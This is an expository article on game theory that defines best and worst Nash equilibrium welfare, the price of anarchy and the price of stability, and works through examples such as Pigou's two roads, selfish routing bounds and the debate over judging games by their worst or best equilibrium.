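# Best and worst Nash equilibrium welfare, the price of anarchy and the price of stability

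## What the best and worst equilibrium measure

In game theory, the best and worst equilibrium welfare of a game are the highest and lowest total payoffs its players can get at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. A game often has several equilibria, and their totals can differ widely. For example, the firms in an industry may all use a good technical standard or all use a poor one, and in either case a firm that switches alone loses compatibility with the rest and gains nothing. Economists and computer scientists compare equilibrium welfare with the optimum, the highest total that any combination of choices would produce. The price of anarchy is the optimum divided by the worst equilibrium welfare, and the price of stability is the optimum divided by the best. Researchers have calculated both ratios for road traffic, communication networks, the scheduling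 of computer jobs and other settings where people make their own choices without central direction.

### Games, equilibria and welfare

A game consists of a set of players, each with a set of strategies and a payoff function that assigns a number to every combination of choices. A strategy profile is one strategy for each player. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, set out the version that most of the literature still uses, with finitely many players and strategies, where everyone acts independently and nobody can communicate or form a coalition. Players may randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each of their strategies, and players who face randomness care about their expected payoff. A profile is pure if nobody randomises and mixed otherwise.

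A Nash equilibrium is a strategy profile in which no player can earn more by changing only their own strategy. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The proof uses a continuous rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards strategies that would do better than the player's current mix. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the rule leaves at least one profile unchanged, and at that profile no player can do better by switching strategies. Nash also pointed out that the equilibria form a closed set, meaning that any profile that a sequence of equilibria approaches is also an equilibrium. Since expected payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities, every finite game has a best and a worst equilibrium.

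Social welfare is a single number that measures how well the players do as a group. It is usually the sum of their payoffs or, where payoffs are costs, the sum of the costs, called the social cost. Other measures can be used, such as the payoff of the worst-off player, and both the function chosen and the units of payoff affect the ratios. The optimum is the highest social welfare of any profile, equilibrium or not. Randomising cannot raise it, because the expected total of a mixed profile is an average of the totals of pure ones.

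The following two-player game illustrates all of this. Each player chooses C, A or B. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | C | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **A** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The optimum is a total payoff of 10, at (C,C). That profile is not an equilibrium, since either player can raise their own payoff from 5 to 6 by moving to A. The move lowers the other player's payoff from 5 to 0, so the total drops from 10 to 6.

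At (A,A) each player gets 4, and a player who switches to B or C gets 0, so (A,A) is an equilibrium with a total payoff of 8. At (B,B) each player gets 1, and a player who switches gets 0, so (B,B) is also an equilibrium, with a total payoff of 2. No other pure profile is an equilibrium. If one player plays A and the other plays C, the one playing C gets 0 and would get 4 by switching to A. If one player plays B and the other plays A or C, the other player gets 0 and would get 1 by switching to B.

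There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses A with probability 1/5 and B with probability 4/5. Against this mix, A earns 4 × 1/5 = 0.8 and B earns 1 × 4/5 = 0.8, while C earns nothing, because C earns a payoff only against C. Each player is therefore indifferent between A and B and cannot gain by deviating. Each expects 0.8, so the total is 1.6. The better action gets the smaller probability because each player's probabilities have to keep the *other* player indifferent. Since A is worth four times as much as B when matched, it must be matched a quarter as often.

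These three are the only equilibria. Nash observed that no equilibrium can use a dominated strategy, meaning one that earns less than some other strategy whatever the other players do. Neither A nor B alone dominates C, but a mixture of them does. Playing A with probability 9/10 and B with probability 1/10 earns 3.6 against A, 0.1 against B and 5.4 against C, while C earns 0, 0 and 5. Without C, A and B are equally good only when the other player chooses A with probability 1/5.

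### From two totals to two ratios

Among pure equilibria, the best equilibrium welfare of this game is 8 and the worst is 2. Nash defined similar quantities for individual players, an "upper value" and a "lower value", which are the most and the least a player gets at any equilibrium. The best and worst group totals can't be derived from these values. In one of Nash's examples, one equilibrium gives the two players 1 and 2, and another gives them 2 and 1. Each player's upper value is 2, which adds up to 4, but no equilibrium has a total above 3. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) defines the group totals directly as MaxNE and MinNE, the highest and lowest social welfare over the equilibria that satisfy a stated requirement on a system's behaviour.

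A total payoff of 2 is hard to judge without knowing the best possible total, so both measures compare an equilibrium total with the optimum. In the three-action game, the price of anarchy uses the worst equilibrium and is 10 ÷ 2 = 5, while the price of stability uses the best equilibrium and is 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25. When payoffs are costs, the equilibrium cost is divided by the optimal cost instead. *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2007) traces the price of anarchy to a 1999 paper and the price of stability to a 2003 paper. It gives the example of a prisoner's dilemma in which each player bears a cost of 4 at the only equilibrium but would bear a cost of 2 if both cooperated. The total cost is 8 at the equilibrium and 4 at the optimum, so both ratios equal 2.

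When payoffs are gains, papers differ on whether to put the equilibrium welfare or the optimal welfare in the numerator. *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (2021) puts the equilibrium on top, so its ratios never exceed 1 and a guarantee might be "at least 1/2". *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) puts the optimum on top, so the same guarantee becomes "at most 2" and a smaller ratio is better for both gains and costs. With the optimum on top, the price of stability is at least 1, and the price of anarchy is at least as large as the price of stability.

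*Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023) describes the price of anarchy as a pessimistic measure and the price of stability as an optimistic one. Roth (2017), in *The Price of Anarchy and Stability*, says more exactly that they measure how bad things "can and must get", respectively, at equilibrium. Lecture notes by Mądry, Charab and Elguindy (2012) point out that each number is therefore informative mainly in one direction. A price of anarchy near 1 means that every equilibrium is good, but a high one may come from a single bad equilibrium among many good ones. A high price of stability means that every equilibrium is bad, while a low one means only that at least one equilibrium is good.

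Both ratios need a denominator above zero, which some games don't have. In another of Nash's examples, two players have two strategies each, and each player gets 1 at one profile and 0 at the other three. The profile diagonally opposite the good one is an equilibrium, because neither player can reach the good profile by moving alone. Its total is 0, so the price of anarchy is infinite, although the best equilibrium is optimal. The price of anarchy can also be infinite in the games of *Coordination Games on Graphs* (2015), where players on a network pick colours and benefit from matching their neighbours. For every network, one can choose the available colours so that each player has one that no other player has. If all players use these colours, nobody matches a neighbour, and nobody can gain by switching alone.

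With costs, the ratio requires dividing by zero when the optimal cost is zero. Roughgarden and Tardos set the ratio to 1 if the equilibrium cost is also zero and to infinity otherwise. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* (2026), which enumerated every pure profile of 92 games, leaves the ratio of zero to zero undefined. Four of its games have an optimal cost of zero, and in one of them some equilibrium has a positive cost, which no finite multiple of the optimal cost can equal.

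### Loss from incentives and loss from failed coordination

The two ratios fit together through a piece of arithmetic:

$$\frac{\text{optimum}}{\text{worst equilibrium}} = \frac{\text{optimum}}{\text{best equilibrium}} \times \frac{\text{best equilibrium}}{\text{worst equilibrium}}$$

The price of anarchy is the price of stability times the ratio of best to worst equilibrium welfare, because the best equilibrium welfare cancels in the product. For the three-action game with pure equilibria, this gives 5 = 1.25 × 4.

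The two factors have different causes. The first measures the loss from incentives. Even if the players could agree in advance on what to play, each would break an agreement on (C,C) by playing A, so the most they can sustain is 8 out of 10. The second measures the loss from failed coordination. Players at (B,B) would both prefer (A,A), which is also an equilibrium, but neither can get there alone. In payoffs rather than ratios, players at (B,B) fall 8 short of the optimum, 2 because of incentives and 6 because of failed coordination.

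One can pull the game apart to see each factor by itself. Delete B, and what remains is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | C | A |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| **A** | 6, 0 | 4, 4 |

A is now better than C whatever the other player does, so (A,A) is the only equilibrium. The best and worst equilibrium welfare are therefore both 8, the second factor is 1, and both prices equal 1.25. All the loss comes from incentives. Better communication would not reduce it, because the players have no other equilibrium to coordinate on. Only changing the payoffs would help, for example through a fine for playing A or a court-enforced contract.

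Delete C instead, and a pure coordination game remains:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The optimum is now 8, and (A,A) reaches it, so the price of stability is 1. The worst pure equilibrium still yields 2, so the price of anarchy is 4. The players may therefore lose three quarters of the optimal welfare even though their interests agree completely. If everyone believed an announcement that all would play A, they would reach the optimum without any change in payoffs.

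*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) starts from the price of anarchy to measure how well agents cooperate. It looks at the worst equilibrium because of the second kind of loss, since players can end up in a bad equilibrium even when they all want the same thing. The paper's opening example shows the first kind. Two automated cars each choose between a motorway and a coastal road. A car alone on its road gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the coast. Sharing a road lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway and by 2 on the coast. The motorway is better whatever the other car does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), so both take it and the total is 6. If one took the coast, the total would be 8. The equilibrium is unique, so both prices are 4/3. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the optimum leaves one car worse off than at the equilibrium, so the car that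 takes the coast would have to accept a loss or receive compensation.

"Failed coordination" is a slightly inaccurate name for the second factor in some games. Suppose that one equilibrium gives two players payoffs of 3 and 1, another gives them 1 and 9, and every other profile gives them nothing. The totals are 4 and 10, so the price of stability is 1 and, counting only pure equilibria, the second factor accounts for the whole price of anarchy of 2.5. But the first player prefers the equilibrium with the lower total. If the players end up there, the cause may be a conflict over which equilibrium to play, which the first player won, rather than a misunderstanding. The identity still holds, but it does not distinguish a group that missed an outcome everyone wanted from a group in which somebody wanted the worse one.

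### What changes when mixed equilibria count

The price of anarchy depends on which equilibria one counts. Including the mixed equilibrium lowers the worst equilibrium welfare of the three-action game from 2 to 1.6 and raises the price of anarchy from 5 to 10 ÷ 1.6 = 6.25. The price of stability stays at 1.25, so the whole increase comes from the second factor, which rises from 4 to 5. Welfare falls because players who mix in these proportions sometimes choose different actions and get nothing. On average, this happens in 8 of 25 plays, while both choose A in 1 and both choose B in 16.

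Admitting mixed equilibria never lowers the price of anarchy or raises the price of stability. The larger set of equilibria can only lower the worst total and raise the best one, if it changes them at all, and the optimum doesn't change.

Roughgarden and Tardos give an example in which all the loss comes from a mixed equilibrium. Each of *m* jobs is a player that picks one of *m* machines, and its cost is the number of jobs on that machine. At a pure equilibrium every job has a machine to itself, so the total cost is *m*, which is optimal, and the pure price of anarchy is 1. Every job picking a machine at random is also an equilibrium, because each job then expects the same number of other jobs on every machine. That number is (*m* − 1)/*m*, so each job's expected cost is 2 − 1/*m*, and this is the worst equilibrium of the game. The price of anarchy is therefore 1.5 with two jobs and approaches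 2 as *m* grows. How much this matters depends on whether players would keep choosing at random after a few collisions, which the definition of the price of anarchy doesn't address.

Some games have no pure equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin, and one of them wins 1 if the sides match while the other wins 1 if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. The highest and lowest welfare over pure equilibria are then undefined, and so are the price of anarchy and the price of stability. One solution is to allow mixed equilibria, which every finite game has by Nash's theorem. In the mixed equilibrium of matching pennies, both players show each side half the time. Total welfare is 1, as it is at every profile, so both ratios are 1. Another solution is to exclude games without a pure equilibrium. *Diversity-seeking Jump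 Games in Networks* takes its worst case only over games that have an equilibrium, and *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* defines the pure price of anarchy only where a pure equilibrium exists. Readers should check whether a bound on the pure price of anarchy has this condition, because such a bound doesn't cover games without a pure equilibrium.

### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

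Two larger sets of outcomes matter for later results. One is the set of correlated equilibria, a concept Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pure profile from a distribution that everyone knows and privately tells each player only that player's own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player expects to gain by deviating, given what the recommendation reveals about the others. In the three-action game, the mediator could toss a fair coin and recommend (A,A) on heads and (B,B) on tails. A player who hears "A" knows that the other also heard "A", and follows the recommendation. The expected total is 5, which no Nash equilibrium of the game produces. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium in which the mediator draws each player's action independently, so a recommendation reveals nothing about the others. In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression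 of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) argued that the concept needs no actual mediator. If it is common knowledge that all players maximise expected utility, and their beliefs differ only because their information differs, the outcome has to be a correlated equilibrium.

The coarse correlated equilibrium, which goes back to Moulin and Vial in 1978, places a weaker condition on the distribution. Each player decides *before* hearing any recommendation whether to follow it or commit to one fixed strategy, and the distribution qualifies if no player can gain on average by committing. Since the players have fewer ways to deviate, more distributions qualify, including all correlated equilibria. As *Selfish, Local and Online Scheduling via Vector Fitting* (2025) notes, the mixed Nash equilibria are again the cases where the players' strategies are independent. Suppose the mediator in the three-action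 game recommends (C,C) half the time and (B,B) half the time. A player who follows gets (5 + 1) ÷ 2 = 3 on average. Committing to A gives 6 half the time and 0 otherwise, which also averages 3, and committing to C or B averages 2.5 or 0.5. So this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, even though it puts half its weight on C, which no Nash equilibrium uses. It is not a correlated equilibrium, because a player who hears "C" knows that the other will play C and gains by switching to A.

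*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) defines the price of anarchy so that it can be computed over pure, mixed, correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. Each set contains the one before, so, as Roth notes, the ratio for a given game never falls as the set gets larger. In the three-action game it rises from 5 for pure equilibria to 6.25 for mixed equilibria and stays there for the two larger sets. It rises no further because each player at a coarse correlated equilibrium does at least as well as by always playing A or always playing B. If the other player chooses B with probability *b*, always playing B earns *b* and always playing A earns at least 4(1 − *b*). The larger of these is never below 0.8, so the two players' total is never below 1.6. The best equilibrium total also stays the same, at the 8 earned at (A,A). To keep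 players from switching to always playing A, a coarse correlated equilibrium must put at least as much weight on (B,B) as on (C,C), and the total across those two profiles then averages at most 6.

### One game and a class of games

The ratios so far have each been for one game with known payoffs, but most theorems concern a class of games. The price of anarchy of a class is the supremum over its games, which is the smallest number that no game's ratio exceeds. *Simultaneous Contests with Equal Sharing Allocation of Prizes* (2022) defines both ratios by taking the worst case over games. Within each game, it uses the worst equilibrium for the price of anarchy and the best equilibrium for the price of stability.

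For the class of all games, the supremum is infinite. Roughgarden and Tardos show this with the prisoner's dilemma, where the ratio grows without bound if the costs at equilibrium grow while the optimum stays fixed. Useful results need a narrower class, and the standard one is congestion games, in which players choose resources, such as roads, whose cost depends on how many use them. In an example that goes back to the economist Pigou, a large number of drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and a road that takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. The second road never takes longer than the first, so everyone uses it and takes an hour. The average time is lowest, at three quarters of an hour, when half of the drivers take each road, so the price of anarchy and the price of stability are both 4/3.

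Mądry and colleagues then prove that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any network where a very large number of drivers travel between the same two points and the time on each road is a linear function of its traffic. The bound holds however many roads there are and however they connect, and two roads are enough to reach it. It does not extend to all nonlinear functions. If the time on the second road is *x* to the power *d* instead, the ratio grows without limit as *d* increases.

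Calculating the ratio for many games does not prove a bound for every game of that type. *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition* reports a largest pure price of anarchy of 5 among the games it enumerated, in a four-traveller game where the optimum has a cost of 2 and the worst equilibrium has a cost of 10. The paper presents this figure as an exact result for those games only, with no implication for others of the same type.

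The identity that splits the price of anarchy into two factors holds for each individual game, but not necessarily for a class of games. For example, a class might contain only the prisoner's dilemma and the coordination game obtained above by deleting an action. If we count only pure equilibria, the price of anarchy of this class is 4, from the coordination game, and its price of stability is 1.25, from the prisoner's dilemma. Their ratio is 3.2, but the best equilibrium is not 3.2 times as good as the worst in either game.

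## The case for judging a game by its worst equilibrium

The case for the worst equilibrium began when Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case Equilibria*, asked how much performance the Internet loses because its users and service providers act for themselves, with no authority to make them aim for the best overall performance. Earlier researchers had compared the optimum with the *best* equilibrium, which shows how well players could do if they coordinated implicitly. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou used the worst equilibrium because they wanted to measure the loss from having no coordination, when nothing leads players to a good equilibrium.

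### A guarantee in the style of approximation algorithms

Computer scientists already had two measures of this kind. Many optimisation problems take too long to solve exactly, so programmers use a fast approximation algorithm and prove that its solution has at most, say, twice the optimal cost on any input. An online algorithm has to make decisions while its input is still arriving, and researchers compare its cost in the worst case with that of a planner who knew the whole input in advance. Approximation ratios measure the loss from limited computing power, and the ratios for online algorithms measure the loss from missing information. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou presented their ratio as a third measure, for the loss from missing coordination. They called it the coordination ratio, and Papadimitriou renamed it the price of anarchy in 2001.

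A bound on the price of anarchy is useful because it covers every equilibrium, just as a worst-case bound on an algorithm covers every input. If the price of anarchy is at most 1.5, the players' cost at any equilibrium is at most 1.5 times the optimum. Roughgarden (2015) points out in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* that the analyst then doesn't have to predict which equilibrium will arise. A bound on the price of stability doesn't give this assurance because it covers only the best equilibrium.

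### Two users and two links

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou tried the idea on a simple network of identical links between two points. Each user sends all of their traffic over one link. A user's delay is the total traffic on that link. The social cost is the expected traffic on the busiest link, not the sum of the users' delays.

Suppose there are two links and two users with one unit of traffic each, and each user picks a link by tossing a fair coin. This is an equilibrium because both links have the same expected delay. Half the time the users pick the same link and the busiest link carries 2 units. Otherwise it carries 1, so the social cost, which is the expected load on the busiest link, is 3/2. The optimum is 1, with one user on each link, and this is also an equilibrium because a user who moved would face a delay of 2. The price of stability of this game is therefore 1, and its price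 of anarchy is at least 3/2.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou then proved that two identical links never do worse than 3/2, however many users there are and however much traffic each one has. Let $w_i$ be the traffic of user *i* and *W* the total. Let $q_i$ be the probability that user *i* ends up on the busiest link, with some fixed rule for ties. The social cost is then the sum of $q_i w_i$ over all users. Two users can both be on the busiest link only if they choose the same link, so

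$$q_i + q_k \le 1 + t_{ik},$$

where $t_{ik}$ is the probability that *i* and *k* choose the same link. The equilibrium condition limits these collisions. User *i* could always pick the link on which the others send less traffic on average, so the traffic that *i* expects to meet is at most half of what the others send, or $(W - w_i)/2$. Multiplying the inequality by $w_k$, adding it up over all the other users and rearranging gives

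$$\text{social cost} \le \left(\tfrac{3}{2} - q_i\right) W + \left(2q_i - \tfrac{3}{2}\right) w_i .$$

The optimum is at least *W*/2, since some link must carry at least half the traffic, and at least $w_i$, since some link must carry all of user *i*'s traffic. If some $q_i$ is 3/4 or more, neither bracket is negative, and substituting these two bounds shows that the social cost is at most 3/2 times the optimum. If every $q_i$ is below 3/4, the social cost is at most 3*W*/4, which is also at most 3/2 times the optimum.

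An equilibrium can be bad even when no user chooses a link by tossing a coin. Suppose that one link has speed 1 and the other has speed 1.6, that delay is traffic divided by speed, and that one user has 1 unit of traffic and the other has 1.6. At the optimum, the larger user takes the faster link and both have a delay of 1. If they swap links, the larger user has a delay of 1.6 on the slow link, but switching would raise it to 2.6 ÷ 1.6 = 1.625. The smaller user has a delay of 0.625, which switching would raise to 2.6. Neither gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium, and its longest delay is 1.6 times the optimum. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou showed that for two links of unequal speed the ratio can reach the golden ratio, about 1.618, which this example does if the golden ratio replaces 1.6 as both the speed and the traffic.

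With more links, the loss from random choice grows. For *m* users with one unit each and *m* identical links, the optimum and the best equilibrium both stay at 1. If the users choose at random, the expected traffic on the busiest link is 3/2 for two links, about 1.89 for three and about 2.13 for four. This is the textbook problem of finding how many balls land in the fullest bin when *m* balls are thrown at random into *m* bins. The expected number grows in proportion to log *m* / log log *m*, which is slow but has no limit. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou conjectured that the worst ratio for identical links grows no faster than this, but they could prove only a much higher upper bound, roughly the square root of *m* log *m*. Mavronicolas and Spirakis proved the conjectured bound in a special case in 2001, and Czumaj and Vöcking (2002), in *Tight bounds for worst-case equilibria*, proved it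 in general. If the links may have different speeds, the worst ratio grows slightly faster, in proportion to log *m* / log log log *m*.

### Pigou's two roads

The best-known bound on the price of anarchy concerns road traffic, and Pigou's example of two roads reaches this bound. Drivers choose between a road that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of them use it.

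At equilibrium everyone takes the variable road, and the average time is 1 hour. For any other split, the average time is

$$x \cdot x + (1 - x) \cdot 1 = 1 - x + x^2 .$$

The slope of this expression is 2*x* − 1, so the minimum is at *x* = 1/2, where the average time is 3/4 of an hour. The ratio of the average time at equilibrium to this minimum is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3.

Drivers overuse the variable road because they ignore the delay they cause. An additional driver spends *x* hours on it and slows down everyone already there by a total of another *x* hours, so the trip adds 2*x* hours to total travel time. A planner would stop sending drivers that way once 2*x* reached 1, but drivers keep choosing it until *x* reaches 1. Nobody would lose from the planner's solution in this example, because half of the drivers would take half an hour and the other half would take the hour that everyone spends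 at equilibrium.

The ratio grows if congestion sets in more sharply. With a time of *x*² on the second road it is 1.626, with *x*³ it is 1.896 and with *x*⁴ it is 2.151. As the exponent rises, the optimal average time falls towards zero, because a planner can keep a small share of the drivers on the constant road and leave almost no delay on the other. At equilibrium everyone still takes an hour.

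### No network with affine delays does worse than 4/3

A delay is affine if it is a fixed time plus a multiple of the traffic on the road, as on both of Pigou's original roads. *How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) proves that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in every network with affine delays, even if drivers have different starting points and destinations.

Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses give a much shorter proof in *A Geometric Approach to the Price of Anarchy in Nonatomic Congestion Games*. Let $f_e$ be the equilibrium traffic on road *e* and $g_e$ the traffic on it under any other plan that gets everyone to their destination. With traffic *x*, road *e* has a travel time $c_e(x)$ made up of a fixed time $b_e$ and a further $a_e$ for each unit of traffic, and neither number is negative. Let *C*(*f*) and *C*(*g*) be the total travel times of the two plans.

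Imagine first that the time on every road stays fixed at its equilibrium level. Every driver is already on a quickest route, so moving the drivers to plan *g* could not reduce the total:

$$C(f) = \sum_e f_e\, c_e(f_e) \le \sum_e g_e\, c_e(f_e) .$$

The right-hand side uses the wrong times for plan *g*, because the times would change with the traffic. Correcting for this gives

$$C(f) \le C(g) + \sum_e g_e \big(c_e(f_e) - c_e(g_e)\big) .$$

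The last step is to bound the correction on each road. If *g* puts at least as much traffic on the road as *f* does, the correction is zero or negative. Otherwise it equals $a_e\, g_e (f_e - g_e)$. Since $g_e$ and $f_e - g_e$ add up to $f_e$, their product is at most $f_e^2/4$. The correction is therefore at most $a_e f_e^2/4$, which is at most a quarter of the road's equilibrium cost $f_e\, c_e(f_e)$. Adding up over all roads gives *C*(*f*) ≤ *C*(*g*) + *C*(*f*)/4, so the equilibrium cost is at most 4/3 of the cost of any other plan, including the optimal one.

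In Pigou's example, every step holds with equality because the variable road has no fixed time and the optimal plan puts half of the equilibrium traffic on it, which maximizes the product.

The theorem also limits how much a new road can increase travel time. Suppose drivers have two routes, each made up of one road that always takes an hour and one that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it. They split evenly, and each trip takes 90 minutes. A planner then adds a link that takes no time and lets drivers combine the two variable roads. Everyone does so, and each trip takes two hours, an outcome known as Braess's paradox. The old traffic pattern is still possible in the new network, so the new optimal travel time is no higher than the old equilibrium travel time. With affine delays, a new road can therefore raise total travel time by at most a third, and this example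 reaches that limit.

If delays can rise arbitrarily steeply, the ratio of equilibrium delay to optimal delay has no finite bound. But Roughgarden and Tardos showed that total delay at equilibrium never exceeds total delay under the optimal plan for twice as much traffic. For links that behave like queues, where delay rises steeply as traffic approaches capacity, this means that doubling every link's capacity reduces total delay at least as much as controlling everyone's route. With affine delays, Correa and colleagues show that equilibrium delay is no greater than optimal delay for just 25 per cent more traffic.

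### Why the best and worst equilibria cost the same in these networks

The 4/3 theorem is often the first example in an introduction to the price of anarchy, but it doesn't depend on choosing the worst equilibrium. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten showed in 1956 that all equilibria of the routing networks the theorem covers have the same total travel time.

Their argument uses a potential function, the sum over all roads of the area under the delay curve from zero up to the current traffic. If a few drivers switch routes, the potential changes by the number of drivers times the difference in travel time between the two routes. A traffic pattern is therefore an equilibrium exactly when no small switch lowers the potential. Delays never fall as traffic rises, so the potential is convex (bowl-shaped), and every equilibrium is a global minimum.

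Suppose two different traffic patterns are both minima. A convex function is flat between two minima, so if the patterns put different amounts of traffic on a road, its delay must be the same at both levels. Every road, and therefore every driver's trip, takes equally long in both patterns. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are equal in each network, so judging a game by its best equilibrium would give the same theorem. Both reach 4/3 in Pigou's example.

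This changes when each driver is a noticeable part of the traffic. *Price of Anarchy* (Kesselheim, 2020) gives a version of Pigou's example with four drivers, in which one road always takes 4 units of time and the other takes as many units as it has drivers. The optimum is two drivers on each road, with a total travel time of 12. If all four use the variable road, the total is 16, and nobody gains by switching because the other road also takes 4. If only three use it, the total is 13, and the fourth driver gains nothing by joining them because the trip would still take 4. Both arrangements are equilibria, so the price of anarchy for pure equilibria is 16/12 and the price of stability is 13/12. For affine delays in general, the worst-case price of anarchy for pure equilibria rises from 4/3 to 5/2 when the number of drivers is finite.

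### At least half the optimum in valid utility games

Vetta's bound for what he called valid utility games is the welfare counterpart of the 4/3 theorem for cost. A typical case is a market in which each firm chooses where to open branches. Social welfare depends only on the set of locations that have a branch. Adding a location never reduces welfare, but it adds less when more locations already have branches. Each player's payoff must be at least the amount by which welfare would fall if that player took no part, and the payoffs together must not exceed total welfare.

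Every equilibrium of such a game has at least half of the optimal welfare, so the price of anarchy is at most 2. In a short proof, Roughgarden takes an equilibrium and lets each firm in turn consider switching to the locations it would have at the optimum.

1. No firm gains by switching, so its equilibrium payoff is at least what it would earn at its optimal locations.
2. By the condition on individual payoffs, that is at least the welfare its optimal locations would add to the other firms' current ones.
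3. By diminishing returns, that is at least the welfare they would add if *all* current locations, and the optimal locations of the firms earlier in the list, were already open.

Together, the firms' additions in step 3 expand the equilibrium set of locations to one that includes all the optimal locations. The total welfare they add is therefore at least the optimal welfare minus the equilibrium welfare. The payoffs add up to at most the equilibrium welfare. So the equilibrium welfare is at least that difference, which makes it at least half the optimal welfare.

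A market with two firms comes close to the limit. Town A is worth 1 and town B is worth 0.99. The newer firm can open only in A, while the older firm can choose either town and wins all the customers if both firms are in A. The older firm earns 1 in A and 0.99 in B, so it chooses A. Welfare is then 1, but it would be 1.99 if the older firm chose B. The newer firm earns nothing, which the conditions allow because its branch adds nothing to welfare. If the firms split the customers of a shared town equally, the older firm would earn only 0.5 in A and would choose B. The worst case comes from how the market divides a town's value, and the guarantee of one half holds for any division that meets the two conditions.

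Vetta's result also covers mixed equilibria, so it applies even to the valid utility games that have no pure equilibrium.

### The objection from outliers

The main objection to the price of anarchy is that a high value may come from one equilibrium that nobody expects to see. *Prices of Anarchy and Stability* (Hoefer, 2024) describes a game in which two players choose between A and B. If they match, each has a cost of 1, and if they don't, each has a cost of 100. Both ways of matching are equilibria, and both are optimal, with a total cost of 2. But each player tossing a fair coin is also an equilibrium, with an expected total cost of 101. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 for pure equilibria and 50.5 when mixed equilibria are included.

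That equilibrium holds only while the odds are exactly even. If one player thinks the other is 51 per cent likely to choose A, A has an expected cost of 49.51 and B one of 51.49, so the player will always choose A. The other player should then do the same. For two people who can talk, or who have played a few rounds, the expected cost of 50.5 is a very poor guide to what will happen.

Pure equilibria can be just as sensitive to small changes. In Kesselheim's game with four drivers, the equilibrium with a cost of 16 exists only because both roads then take 4. If the constant road took 3.9 instead, one driver would leave the crowded road, and every pure equilibrium would cost 12.9 against an optimum of 11.8. Cutting that road's time by 2.5 per cent lowers the price of anarchy for pure equilibria from 1.33 to 1.09.

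Some bad equilibria are harder to dismiss. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a crossing and each can cross or stop. Stopping costs 1, crossing costs nothing if the other driver stops, and a crash costs each driver 100. The pure equilibria, in which one driver crosses and the other stops, have a total cost of 1, which is optimal. There is also a mixed equilibrium in which each driver crosses with probability 1/100. Crossing then has an expected cost of 100 × 1/100 = 1, the same as stopping, so the expected total cost is 2 and the price of anarchy is at least 2. The mixed equilibrium is the only one in which both drivers behave the same way. If they are strangers and no rule of the road gives either priority, it is arguably the most plausible of the three.

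A similar complaint applies to a bound for a whole class of games, because a single unusual game can determine it. Correa and colleagues acknowledge this for road traffic. Transport engineers usually model delays with polynomials of degree four, for which the worst-case ratio is 2.151, but the largest ratio in one set of computer studies on realistic networks was only 1.15.

### A guarantee, not a prediction

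Defenders of the measure reply that it is meant to bound the loss in welfare, not to forecast what players will do. Roughgarden (2013), in *Lectures Notes on Algorithmic Game Theory*, describes the aim as finding the conditions under which the price of anarchy is guaranteed to be close to 1, so that selfish behaviour does little harm. Implausible equilibria don't undermine such a guarantee. If even the worst equilibrium is good, the plausible ones are too, and nobody has to settle which those are.

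I think this reply works only when the price of anarchy is low, so it answers just part of the objection. A bound of 4/3, for example, is informative about every equilibrium.

 A value of 50.5 shows only that some equilibrium is bad, and whether players would ever end up there is a separate question.

A high price of anarchy can still be a reason to look more closely at the class of games. The proof of the 4/3 bound has some slack because it ignores the fixed part of each road's travel time, which Correa and colleagues take into account. If every road takes at least half as long when empty as it does at equilibrium, their bound falls from 4/3 to 8/7 for affine delays, and from 2.151 to about 1.37 for polynomials of degree four. These bounds still hold for every equilibrium, but the narrower class excludes examples like Pigou's, in which one road takes no time when empty.

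The price of anarchy is less suitable for ranking two systems. Pigou's roads have a price of anarchy of 4/3 and Hoefer's matching game has one of 50.5. Yet Pigou's drivers always take a third longer than they need to, while Hoefer's players lose nothing if they manage to match. A designer who chose between such systems on the price of anarchy alone would pick Pigou's roads and accept the certain loss. That choice is reasonable if the players can't communicate and a mismatch would be a disaster, but not if a single announcement would get everyone to choose A.

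## The case for judging a game by its best equilibrium

If someone can propose an equilibrium to all the players, as in Hoefer's matching game, the worst equilibrium is a poor measure of what the group can achieve.

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, argue that users of most computer networks connect through a protocol, a set of rules that in effect proposes a solution to everyone. Each user can accept or reject the proposal, and it lasts only if no user gains by departing from it alone. The designer therefore has to propose a Nash equilibrium and may as well choose the best one. They call it "the optimal solution that can be proposed from which no user will defect". The price of stability then measures what the designer loses by being unable to force users to follow a proposal. They consider the price of anarchy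 more suitable where there is essentially no protocol.

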